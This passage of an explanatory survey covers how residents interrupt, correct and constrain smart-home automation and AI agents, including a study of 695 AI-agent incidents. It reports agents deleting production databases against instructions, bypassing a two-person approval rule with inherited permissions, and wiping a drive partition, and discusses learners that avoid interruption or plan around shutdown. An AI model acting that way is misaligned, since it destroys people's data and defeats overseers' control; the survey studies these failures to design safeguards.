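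Ahsan and colleagues tested the settings in an emulation, using workloads based on records from three homes and on public collections of smart-home applications. In one scenario, four family members started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. Across the scenarios, eventual visibility was at most about 23 per cent slower than the usual method of sending commands as they arrive, which can leave devices in contradictory states. When devices failed, eventual visibility cancelled more routines than the stricter settings did, but it rolled back the smallest share of those routines' commands. Under global strict visibility, that share levelled off at around half.

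These results show that the method is fast enough for a home and keeps its records consistent, but not how residents would react to a window that closes and then reopens by itself. Rollback is also a physical action, so the system should check that it is safe first. It may have started raining since the window closed, or a child may have climbed onto the sill.

SafeHome assumes that a failed device has stopped, and it treats a device as failed if it doesn't answer a test message within a tenth of a second. If the air conditioner started but then lost its connection, SafeHome would open the window beside a running air conditioner. It does not deal with devices that report false information, such as a window that reports itself closed while a book is holding it open. Ahsan and colleagues list user interruptions among the features that a full operating system for homes would still need. SafeHome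 can cancel a routine because a device has failed, but a resident who sees that something is wrong would need a separate way to stop the routine.

However, it runs on a device inside the home, so cloud and internet outages don't affect it. A Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, took about one millisecond to schedule a routine with ten commands.

### Evidence from 695 incidents with AI agents

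AI agents based on language models choose their own steps, so nobody has marked each command as required or optional in advance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied what people could do when such agents and other AI systems failed. They started with the 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for product names, the tag "agentic" and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then removed 255 that didn't involve an actual agent, hadn't caused a failure or harm, or hadn't arisen in the interaction between an agent and people, which left 695.

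They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also distinguished low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, from high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and people delegated, approved or watched. About 35 per cent of the incidents involved high autonomy.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
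| Unclear agent role | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | They couldn't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It did more than they had asked | 261 | 91 |
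| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had consequences | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | They saw the failure too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | They couldn't reverse or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moved away from its role or their wishes | 56 | 13 |
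| Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions spread to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | They came to rely on it too much | 54 | 5 |

The counts cover only failures that journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for all 2,775 such records, they missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the relevant ones. However, none of the 23 needed a new category. High-autonomy incidents tend to be more recent, so a difference between the two groups may partly reflect newer products.

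The study's main limitation for ubiquitous computing is that the incidents mostly involve software. Wang and colleagues don't count embedded devices separately, and only a few of the cases they describe involve one. These include the Alexa speaker that the police unplugged, another that sent a couple's private conversation to the husband's employee, and a Tesla whose driver died while relying on its Autopilot. The study can therefore help find weaknesses in controls, but it can't show how often they occur in homes.

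Instructions do not reliably limit what an agent does. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition. Telling a home assistant never to light the gas fire is therefore a weaker safeguard than giving it no command that can light one. Permissions also need to be set carefully. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

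The available ways to stop these systems were often too crude or too slow. The design company Figma turned off an entire tool because it had copied Apple's weather app. Software at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it, and stopping it couldn't recall the technicians already on the road. A coding agent working for the company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. People can't be expected to notice, understand and stop a deletion that quickly, so the system needs a delay or an approval step before the deletion starts.

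Wang and colleagues conclude that people need controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, and that designers have to provide for reversal before the agent acts. Their cases support this. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent was testing what it could do with a gym's booking system when it removed a member from a waiting list. She had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. When asked to undo the removal, the agent reported that it couldn't restore her place.

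## From repeated corrections to lasting changes

A resident who presses "stay warm" every Friday evening is doing by hand what the schedule could do for her. She can change the schedule or write a rule, or the system can learn a new default from what she does. Each of these changes stays in effect long after people have stopped thinking about it, so a mistake in it can do more harm than one wrong button press.

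### Events, states and forgotten endings

Most smart-home software lets people write trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". A fuller version adds a WHILE clause for conditions that must hold when the event occurs, as in "IF the front door opens WHILE it is dark, THEN turn on the hall light".

An event happens at one moment, such as the temperature falling below 20 °C, while a state lasts for some time, such as the temperature being below 20 °C. Suppose a resident saves the rule "IF the temperature falls below 20 °C, THEN turn on the heating" when the room is already at 18 °C. The heating stays off because the temperature is already below 20 °C and can't fall below it again until the room has warmed up.

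Actions differ in a similar way. A coffee machine finishes brewing by itself, but a light stays on until something turns it off. Huang and Cakmak (2015) found in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that people often forget this. They asked 42 people to write rules that would set a thermostat to 72 °F when the outdoor temperature was below 40 °F (about 4 °C) and keep it off otherwise. Thirty-three wrote the rule that turned the heating on, but only six also wrote the rule that turned it off again.

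The wording of a rule affects what people expect. Given a rule that turned on the lights at 6 p.m., 39 of the 42 participants correctly expected them to stay on, but 15 expected a rule that turned up the thermostat "if it is snowing" to let the heating go off by itself when the snow stopped. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) likewise examined how word choice affects what people think a machine will do, in a study of 11 people without programming experience. It recommends interfaces that word events and states precisely. The study was small and intended as a first step towards a larger one.

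Some faults are much more trivial. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes an automation that never started because its author had misspelled the name of a state.

Repairing a rule is also hard. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, gave 30 people rules that were almost right and asked them to fix the faults in a simulated house. Ten participants worked without special tools on five tasks each. They misunderstood the parts of a rule in 21 of their 50 attempts, for instance by confusing IF with WHILE, and all 21 failed. Some added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" and expected the rule to run at ten as well, but the change meant it would almost never run. Programming experience could be a hindrance. Seven participants, six of them experienced programmers, gave up on a task involving a garage door because they wanted to use a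 loop, which these rules don't support.

### A heating rule and a window rule that undo each other

Rules can also fail when each of them is correct. Suppose that a household has these four:

- IF the temperature falls below 20 °C, THEN turn the heating on.
- IF the temperature rises above 23 °C, THEN turn the heating off.
- IF the temperature rises above 22 °C, THEN open the window.
- IF the temperature falls below 21 °C, THEN close the window.

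On a winter night, the heating warms the closed room by 2 °C an hour. When the window is open, the room cools by 6 °C an hour, even with the heating on.

| Time | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 20 °C | The heating comes on |
| 23:00 | 22 °C | The window opens |
| 23:10 | 21 °C | The window closes |
| 23:40 | 22 °C | The window opens again |

The room never reaches 23 °C, so the heating runs all night. The window opens twelve times before seven in the morning. No two rules send contradictory commands to the same device at the same time, so software that only compares commands would miss the conflict. To detect it, the software must also take into account that an open window cools the room.

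The obvious repair is to let the window open only WHILE the heating is off. However, the temperature passes 22 °C when the heating is still on, so the window stays closed. The heating stops at 23 °C. If the sun then warms the room to 26 °C, the window still doesn't open, because the event that should open it, passing 22 °C, is over.

Tools can help people find such faults. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, which highlights possible problems in a whole set of rules and lets people simulate the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 users, it helped them identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

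### Checking rules against a safety property

Instead of predicting every sequence of events, a resident can state what must never happen, for example that the window is open while the heating is on. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap* (2019), describe a system that turns such a statement into rules or repairs existing ones. It first translates the statement into a logical formula:

G(heating on → window closed)

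G means "at all times", and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". AutoTap then models the devices' possible states and the events that move them between states, including the effects of existing rules. It finds the steps that lead to a violation and looks for rules that remove them. It also has to leave permitted behaviour available, since otherwise it could satisfy the formula by never letting the window open.

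Zhang and He give the example of a window that should stay closed in the rain. Most people would probably write "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window". AutoTap adds a second rule for the case where the window opens after the rain has started.

The rules cannot control the rain, so the window has to close. In the heating example, either the heating or the window could be adjusted. If opening the window turns the heating off, the temperature moves between 20 and 22 °C. If the window closes again whenever the heating is on, the room reaches 23 °C and the heating stops. Both solutions satisfy the formula, so somebody has to choose between comfort, fresh air and cost.

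AutoTap's designers asked 71 owners of smart devices to write down ten properties each. Nearly all the properties fitted one of seven templates, including "The stove should always be off if no one is home." In a second study, 78 people expressed everyday wishes either as rules or as properties. For each of the 14 wishes, a larger share of people got it right with properties than with rules. AutoTap then produced rules for 157 of the 158 correct sets of properties.

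This is good evidence that many people find it easier to state a limit than to write all the rules that enforce it. But the check covers only the limits somebody has thought of, and it assumes that the devices behave as modelled. If the window motor jams, the window can stay open in the rain even though every rule is correct.

### Standing permissions outside the model

A standing permission has to be more precise than a one-off approval, because nobody reviews the individual actions it covers. Residents may also want separate permissions for sensing, remembering, inferring, sharing and acting. Someone might accept a motion sensor in the hall but object to a year-long record of when she came home.

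| Power | Example of a permission | How something outside the AI model can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | The microphone may work from 07:00 to 22:00 | A timer cuts its power at night |
| Remember | The system may keep movement records for a week | The storage software deletes older records |
| Infer | The system may estimate whether a room is occupied, but not who is asleep | The model receives no readings from the bedrooms |
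| Share | Alarms may go to one named relative | The router blocks other destinations |
| Act | The assistant may set the heating between 17 and 22 °C | A gateway rejects any other value |

The gateway is a small program between the assistant and the devices. It checks every command against a list of permissions and blocks any that the list doesn't allow. If the assistant misunderstands "cosy" and requests 26 °C, the heating setting doesn't change and the resident gets a message. Merely telling the model to stay below 22 °C would be a weaker safeguard, as the Replit case showed. The assistant must also have no command for editing the list, or it could give itself more permissions.

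Inference is the hardest power to limit, because a system can draw new conclusions from data it holds for another purpose. Lighting and heating records are often enough to show when a family is on holiday. A filter can stop the assistant from announcing that conclusion, but only withholding or deleting the data reliably stops the assistant from reaching it.

Permissions can also outlast their purpose. A family that lets an assistant unlock the door for a builder in March may have forgotten the permission by June. If the permission has an end date, it expires without anyone having to remember it.

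### When interventions call for a new default

Herrmann describes a cycle that connects single interventions to lasting changes. People configure a system and then use it without following every detail. When somebody notices that it is handling a situation badly, she intervenes and watches the result more closely than usual. Afterwards she reflects, perhaps with other users or an expert, on why she had to intervene. This may lead to a reconfiguration, and normal use then continues with the new settings.

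His test for making a permanent change is whether similar interventions are frequent. A driver who has to keep her car off the soil around a tree just once can intervene on that occasion. If the tree is near her home and she parks there daily, she needs a new setting.

Herrmann also applies the test to the brake assistant in trucks. He suggests that if drivers pause it at every motorway entrance, the system could suppress it there automatically and give a clear warning in the cab. This conclusion is risky because frequent pauses show that the assistant annoys drivers at these places, but not that they are safe without it. It would be better to improve how the assistant recognises merging cars.

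Herrmann doesn't say how often is "frequent". A rough answer compares the trouble of intervening with the cost of a wrong default. Let f be the share of evenings on which the resident presses "stay warm", a the bother of pressing it, and w the cost of heating the room on an evening when nobody wants it. A new default is worthwhile when:

fa > (1 − f)w, or f > w / (a + w)

If an unnecessarily warm evening is four times as bad as pressing the button, f has to exceed 80 per cent. A resident who presses it on nine Fridays out of ten and never on other days presses it on only 13 per cent of all evenings, far too few to justify changing the schedule for the whole week. But she presses it on 90 per cent of Fridays, so she should change the schedule for Fridays. The interventions therefore have to be similar as well as frequent.

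Herrmann and colleagues point out that the exception then becomes the normal case, and vice versa. Once warm Fridays are the default, the same kind of control can restore the old setting for a single Friday when nobody is home.

The system has to record interventions to find such patterns, and Herrmann would like people to add their reasons. These records can be sensitive because, as Herrmann and colleagues observe, a decision to withhold or delete something may reveal more than ordinary use does. They recommend handling these records separately from the data that the services need.

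### What an override reveals and what silence does not

A learning system goes through a similar cycle, but without the reflection. It treats an override, such as turning the thermostat's dial, as information about what people want. But an override shows only that somebody wanted a different result at that moment. The friend who turns the living room up from 21 to 24 °C may have a cold or be sitting in a draught.

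In field research published in 2013, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 users of the Nest learning thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat couldn't recognise the intention behind the behaviour it sensed, and some users developed workarounds. Yang and Newman proposed that people should be able to flag an action as an exception. The product has changed since then, but turning a dial still doesn't record the reason for the adjustment.

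Suppose a thermostat moves its default 30 per cent of the way towards each new setting. If the friend chooses 24 °C on three visits, the default rises from 21 to 21.9, then 22.5, then 23 °C, and the family is left with her preference after she goes home. Herrmann and colleagues describe the same problem with profiles that a visitor's special needs have altered, and suggest that residents should be able to correct the underlying data. If the system can tell who turned the dial, it would be simpler not to learn from guests at all. A manufacturer that trains its next model on overrides from many homes could spread such exceptions much further.

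Silence is even harder to interpret. People may not object because they are content, but they may also be asleep, out of the house or unaware that they can change anything. Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's actions are unwanted and that residents notice and override 30 per cent of these. Of every 100 actions, 3 lead to an override and 97 don't, and 7 of the 97 were unwanted:

7 / 97 ≈ 7.2%

Silence therefore lowers the estimated share of unwanted actions only from 10 to about 7 per cent. A system that treats silence as approval would learn to repeat those unwanted actions.

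Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of learning in their simulated house. One of their tools assumed that an automatic action was a mistake if the user reversed it within a minute. It searched for changes to the rules that would have fixed enough of the past mistakes and ranked them by this score:

score = mistakes fixed − other automatic actions lost − 0.25 × unrequested actions added

Unrequested actions counted for less because people in pilot studies sometimes welcomed them.

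The tool helped people who misunderstood the rules. When participants showed confusion about the parts of a rule, they still found a fully correct repair in 12 of 20 attempts with the tool, compared with none of 21 without a tool. The tool did much worse when participants noticed a fault too late to reverse anything. For a garage door that sometimes stayed open, it offered a correct repair to five of ten participants, and only because of unrelated events in the record. For a gate left open at night, it offered no participant a correct repair.

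Participants in another group marked the mistakes themselves on a timeline of the house's history. They did significantly better than unaided participants on both the garage door and the gate, but took about eleven minutes per task, compared with six for the group whose tool inferred the mistakes. A home system could combine the two methods by learning from quick reversals and occasionally asking about events that nobody was there to see.

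A wrong guess does more harm in health care. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it, been confused, had side effects or decided to refuse it. A system that learns only from the missed dose might send more reminders to someone who has already decided to refuse it. The paper proposes that such systems keep a long-term memory that the person can correct.

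### Learners that avoid or seek interruption

Some systems learn by reinforcement. They try actions and come to prefer those that earn more reward, a number chosen by the designer. An interruption can distort this learning even if the system does not understand what an interruption is. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for every square metre it cleans, and a parent keeps pausing it in the nursery, it may learn to avoid the nursery or to clean it when the parent is away. If the parent always interrupts it by carrying it to its charger, and a full battery earns reward, it may learn to get in her way.

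Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Suppose carrying earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and rain interrupts half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. Trips outside earn 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even when it is dry.

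Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice of action, instead of as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. A method called Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight of future rewards. The "max" term uses the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the robot to do something else. Interruptions therefore don't lower the estimated value of going outside. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next, so forced actions lower the estimate.

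Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, that ordinary Sarsa isn't, and that a modified Sarsa is. Interruptions don't stop a safely interruptible learner from eventually finding the behaviour that would be best without them. The proof for these methods assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other. The robot also has to keep trying every action in every situation, so the probability of interruption can approach certainty only gradually.

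A home meets these conditions poorly because furniture moves, children grow, and a robot can't safely try every action near the stairs. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the stop button works, or cover an assistant that has learned about shutdown from text and can plan to avoid it. It is still useful in practice because it shows that the choice of learning method matters and that designers should keep interruptions out of the reward.

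This conflicts with learning from overrides, because a robot that disregards interruptions when learning can't tell from them that it was doing something wrong. Both are possible if people have separate controls. A pause would stop the robot without affecting what it learns, while a command such as "don't clean here" would tell it to change its behavior.

### Rules written by language models

Residents can now describe what they want to a language model and let it write the rule, but everyday descriptions leave out many details. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) examined complex rules and attributed the difficulty to the rule itself in 62 per cent of cases and to the way people express themselves in 28 per cent. In "When the user sits down, turn on the light near the user", for example, the right lamp depends on where the person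 is. A model can fill such gaps with a plausible guess, but it may be wrong.

Even so, having a model write a rule once is safer than having it decide again every evening. The rule stays the same until somebody changes it, and ordinary software can check it against safety properties before it runs. For example, the software would reject a rule that opens the window at 22 °C if the window could then be open while the heating is on.

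Asking a resident to approve the text of the rule adds less protection than it seems to. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who chose among repairs written by software misread something in 46 of 100 attempts, for instance by taking "above" for "below", and rejected every correct repair in 10. People who edited the rules themselves misread something in only 1 of 50 attempts. The software could show what each repair would have done in the past, but participants used this in only 9 attempts. A search procedure wrote these repairs, not a language model, but people would have the same trouble reading a rule that a model wrote.

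The request should therefore begin with what the rule would have done: "Last month, this rule would have kept the living room warm on four Fridays and one Tuesday." The resident may notice the Tuesday even if she would have overlooked a missing condition in the rule.

Herrmann holds that people should make the final decision on any reconfiguration, and that people who frequently intervene should help make it. In a workplace, an expert might have to approve a retrained model before it is used. Herrmann and colleagues add that some changes require the agreement of everyone they affect. In a shared home, this raises the question of whose preference counts. Ding and colleagues would let people delegate routine tasks almost completely if the tasks carry little risk and are easy to reverse.

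Standing permissions could combine these positions. The system could make small changes by itself within a range that residents have approved, announce them and offer a button to undo them. For example, it might keep the living room at 21 °C until one in the morning on Fridays. Only a resident could raise the upper limit from 22 to 24 °C, using a control that the system can't operate. The limit has to apply to the total change as well as to each step. Otherwise, a system that adds half a degree a month would make the house three degrees warmer in six months, through steps too small to notice.

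## Who may intervene in a shared space

In many homes, one person decides which lasting changes are possible. Suppose one adult bought the thermostat, installed the app and holds the account. His partner, their child and a visiting friend all live with his settings. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who introduce new functions "pilot users" and everyone else "passenger users". Their survey and interviews suggest that this split is common in shared households and affects the habits people form around devices.

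When an app replaces a wall switch, people in the room who don't have an account can no longer operate the device. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, review earlier research in which the more technical member of a household cut others off from a thermostat they used to operate by hand, sometimes without meaning to. In another case, residents didn't know that cameras were sending automatic notifications to their landlord.

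*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) points out that each unrelated housemate counts as a primary user and may bring devices such as cameras. Nobody has overall control, which makes agreement harder to reach.

### What each person can see, stop and change

The table shows the usual position when one person holds the account, though products and families differ.

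| Person | Can usually see | Can usually stop | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with the account | Every device's state and history, from anywhere | Any device, even remotely | Rules, permissions and other people's access |
| Co-resident | What happens in the room, and whatever the owner shares | Devices with a switch or voice control | Tonight's settings |
| Child | What happens in the room | Lamps and music | Whatever a voice assistant accepts from a child |
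| Guest | What happens in the room | Lamps with a wall switch | Very little without asking |
| Domestic worker | What the job requires | What the employer permits | Perhaps the light and temperature |
| Cared-for person | The device, but often not its data | An alarm within reach | Often nothing, because a relative holds the account |
| Other bystander, such as a courier | Perhaps the camera itself | Nothing | Nothing |

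The same person can be in several rows. A grandmother may own the house, receive care in it and have no account. The friend is a guest when she uses the lamp and a bystander when the door camera films her.

### What people would allow and what they use

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States on who should be able to do what in a connected home. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, such as watching live video or deleting a lock's history, and said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

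Averaged over all capabilities, 93.5 per cent of respondents would always give access to a spouse, 18.1 per cent to a visiting relative, 10.3 per cent to a babysitter, 8.3 per cent to the younger child and 0.7 per cent to a neighbour. Answers also differed between functions of the same device. On average, 32.5 per cent would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7 per cent would never let them order goods through it. He et al. therefore propose setting permissions for each capability instead of each device.

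A person's reason for being in the house mattered too. While 57.1 per cent of respondents would never let a visiting relative watch live video, only 33.3 per cent would never let a babysitter watch, because the video could help the babysitter look after the child. Under the default rules that He and colleagues derived from such answers, anyone at home can adjust the lights, visitors can use devices only while they are in the house, and nobody can delete the lock's history.

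Only about 19 people judged each of the 22 capabilities, so the figures for single capabilities are rough. The situations were also hypothetical, and participants answered as the person who grants access. People being watched, such as babysitters, might have different views on who should be allowed to watch them.

Zeng and Roesner tested similar controls in seven households around Seattle, where 19 people used a prototype app for about a month. The app could restrict a device to certain people, or to people in the house or near the device. It could also let a child use a device when an authorised adult was nearby. Anyone denied access could send a request to someone with more authority.

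Only one household kept any restrictions on its devices. Its three flatmates reserved each bedroom's lights for the occupant, and none of them ever tried to switch another's lights. People in the other households mostly trusted each other, or found it more useful to let anyone turn off a forgotten light from elsewhere. Complexity also put people off. At the participants' request, the researchers let them set location limits for each person as well as each device, which raised the number of options per device from 3 to 3n, where n is the number of people. A home with 14 devices and four people would have 168 options.

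The few distinctions people made were sometimes odd. One woman gave her husband a child's privileges because he had accidentally paired some devices several times. She also wanted the nanny to control devices only while in the house, but adding the nanny to the app was too much effort. Another participant let her mother-in-law control the home through an Amazon Echo. The Echo didn't check who was talking, so voice commands bypassed the app's restrictions. An assistant that can operate the whole house needs to apply the permissions of the person talking, not the account holder's.

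Zeng and Roesner recruited people who were interested in smart homes and generally got on well with each other, and most of their devices were lights and simple sensors. The study shows that such households rarely want to stop each other from controlling the lights. It is much weaker evidence about cameras, or about people such as the nanny, whose employer answered for her.

One suggestion is to let anyone near a device use its basic functions, as with a light switch. This would help people without an account, including guests who don't have the app and can use only the controls on the device. Owners benefit from these controls too. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them. They found that owners switch freely between apps and physical controls, and fall back on the physical ones when something breaks.

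### Five ways to settle a disagreement about the heating

People can disagree even when everyone has access. *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2024) gives the example of one resident who wants the lights at half brightness to watch television and another who wants them fully on to read.

Suppose the account holder is upstairs and wants the living room between 18 and 20 °C to save money. His partner is sitting in the living room and wants it between 21 and 23 °C. The software could settle this conflict in five ways.

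| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The latest command wins | Whatever the last person chose | The setting goes up and down until somebody gives up |
| Priority by role | At most 20 °C if the account holder ranks higher | The same person loses every time |
| Priority by room | At least 21 °C, because only she is there | It gives no answer once he comes downstairs |
| Compromise | 20.5 °C | It is too warm for him and too cold for her |
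| Negotiation | Perhaps 21 °C until ten, then 20 °C | It takes time, and the more forceful person may win |

Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2019), in *KRATOS*, combine several of these rules. Their system, Kratos, gives every user a rank, with 0 the highest. In their example, the parents have rank 0, a guest 2 and a child 3. If one person accepts temperatures from l₁ to u₁ and the other from l₂ to u₂, the range that suits both is:

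max(l₁, l₂) to min(u₁, u₂)

If the lower end is above the upper end, as it is here, where the range would run from 21 to 20 °C, no temperature suits both people. When the two people have different ranks, Kratos applies the higher-ranking person's range. When they have the same rank, it proposes the average of their ranges, which here is 19.5 to 21.5 °C, and asks both to agree. If they refuse, it refers the matter to a higher-ranking user or an administrator. No user ranks above two parents with rank 0, and if one of them is the administrator, that parent decides his or her own dispute.

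The calculation is useful when the ranges overlap. If he would accept up to 21.5 °C, the two could settle on 21 to 21.5 °C without an argument. Kratos applies the shared range directly when both people have the same rank. When one outranks the other, it keeps the higher-ranking person's range unless that person accepts the shared one.

Sikder and colleagues collected policies from 43 smart-home users in 14 groups and report that Kratos resolved every conflict. This means the software applied its rules as intended, but it doesn't show whether the users who lost a conflict thought the result was fair.

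A language model could suggest less mechanical compromises. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), simulated family members use one to choose a heater setting based on everyone's preferences, their happiness and the weather. In early trials, the model could suggest settings such as 1 or 100 degrees when it wasn't given a table of normal temperatures. Because the family was simulated, the experiment can't show whether real people would accept a model's decision.

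Priority by room is a sensible default for heating, because the person in the room feels the cold. It needs limits, so that a guest can't run up a large bill and nobody can make the child's room dangerously cold. The adults should negotiate the permanent schedule themselves, since they will live with it for months.

The same default works less well for a camera in a shared bedroom. If one occupant wants it on and the other wants it off, the system cannot average their preferences. Following the latest command would let the first occupant turn the camera back on as soon as the other leaves the room, and priority by role would let the account holder film the other occupant against their will. Here, a request to stop should outrank a request to record, whoever makes it, because losing privacy in one's own bedroom is worse than losing some security footage.

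### Knowing who did it

An intelligible thermostat could show the partner in the cold living room that its target is 20 °C, but she also needs to know who set it. Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems to make people accountable to each other by disclosing who is acting. They argued that computers let people act without being seen. Everyone in the room can see a hand on a thermostat, but not a command sent from upstairs. People have to notice what others are doing to respect it, and they are less likely to behave badly when others can see what they do. Bellotti and Edwards compared this with the telephone, where similar problems led to caller ID. If the thermostat displayed "20°, set from upstairs" and the name of the person who set it, she would know whom to talk to.

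Zeng and Roesner's app sent notifications meant to name the device, the change and the person or process responsible. But the platform it relied on didn't identify who or what had made a change outside the app, so notifications about those changes read only "Triggered by an automation or manually". Most participants left notifications on for every device, and some liked them for home security, but others found them overwhelming. In one home, a person walking through the front door set off four notifications. A message on the device itself would reach the people in the room without interrupting everyone else.

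Disclosing who took an action can also become a form of surveillance. A record of who unlocked the door shows which teenager left it open, but it also shows when she came home. It makes sense to tell the people affected by an action who took it, and to delete the record once they have had time to object.

Some people who influence a home don't live there. For *Breaching the future* (2019), Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues held two focus groups with 20 university staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival. Participants saw an ideal and a disastrous version of life in a man's autonomous home. In the disastrous version, the house opened windows seemingly at random and sent his old car away for recycling without asking him.

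The participants were less interested in how the system worked than in why it acted and which person or company it served. If the house ordered a spare part for the washing machine, they wanted to know whether the choice suited the resident or the manufacturer. One participant asked "who else has a relationship with your house". Nilsson and colleagues distinguish this need for an explanation from social accountability, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in that household. If a five-year-old alone at home shouted for chocolate and popcorn, an order would be easy to explain, but the child isn't entitled to place it and somebody else would have to pay.

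Participants also wanted an off switch, though they saw that its effect must depend on the situation. One described having had a few beers and needing to drive a badly bleeding person to hospital in a car that refuses to start for anyone who has been drinking. Another replied that nobody wants a car to switch itself off at 70 miles an hour. The participants were volunteers interested in technology, and they were reacting to deliberately provocative stories, so the discussions are better evidence of what concerns people have than of how common those concerns are.

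### Lights, shutters and signals for bystanders

A guest can't use an account holder's settings, so she depends on what she can see and reach. Several controls could help her, but each requires her to trust something different.

A recording light shows people nearby that a camera or microphone is on. It is most reliable when the same circuit powers both the sensor and the light, because software then can't turn on one without the other. Even a reliable light doesn't show who is watching or how long they will keep the recording. On a smart speaker, people may also be unsure whether a light means the microphone is off or the device is listening.

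A physical shutter gives a guest better evidence that she isn't being filmed, because she can see that it covers the lens whatever the software is doing. It doesn't block sound, and the host can open it again after she leaves the room. A mute button that disconnects the microphone protects a conversation, but nobody can turn the microphone back on by voice. To use either control, she has to know that the device is there and feel able to touch it in someone else's house.

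"Guest mode" can mean that visitors get limited control of the devices, or that the devices store less data while visitors are present. Only the second kind protects visitors' privacy, and the host usually has to turn it on. If the host mentions it when visitors arrive, they have a chance to ask for it.

Camera glasses are harder to deal with because the camera moves with its wearer. A recording light on the frame can be too small to notice in sunshine, and the wearer may cover it. A bystander's phone could instead broadcast a request not to record. The glasses would have to receive the request, work out which person in the picture sent it, and blur that person or stop recording. Every step can fail, and others could use the signal to track the phone. Without a legal duty or an agreement among manufacturers, a device could also ignore the request.

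Zeng and Roesner's study gives some reason to doubt that people notice quiet signals. Their app had a silent, permanent notification listing nearby devices, but most participants never noticed it, partly because it worked only on Android phones and few participants had one. The app couldn't report when a camera or voice assistant was recording, so the finding that participants were unconcerned about privacy doesn't extend to those devices. In He and colleagues' survey, 81 per cent of those asked about live video thought that the camera's location should affect who could watch it. The most dependable protection for a guest is therefore to have no camera in the room where she sleeps.

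### Remote access in an abusive relationship

Everything so far assumes that people mostly wish each other well. Zeng and Roesner cite research on domestic abuse in which abusers harassed victims by controlling devices remotely and passed this off as automatic behaviour. If an abuser turns the heating off whenever a woman is home alone, she may blame a fault or doubt her own memory. Unless the system identifies who sent the command, she can't prove that someone turned it off.

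Rules that suit most couples can make abuse worse. People told He and colleagues that they would give a spouse access to almost everything, but a rule based on that preference would give an abusive spouse the same access. A ranking such as Kratos's would automatically enforce the settings of an abuser who had the higher rank. Zeng and Roesner acknowledge that their app can't stop a malicious administrator from denying a victim control of the home or overriding limits on remote access.

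Some design choices would reduce the harm. Controls in the room could override remote commands for light and heat, and doors should always open from the inside. The system could show every adult resident which accounts have access, without requiring the administrator's permission. A procedure could end a separated partner's access without his cooperation.

None of these measures is enough on its own. An abuser who still lives in the home can also use the controls in the room, and removing his access may alert him and provoke retaliation. A victim may therefore need to make a safety plan with a support service before she changes any settings. A history that nobody can delete preserves evidence of harassment, but it may also show the abuser when she left the house. Zeng and Roesner likewise point out that administrator roles let parents protect children but also let abusers control partners.

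### A carer's camera and a patient's off switch

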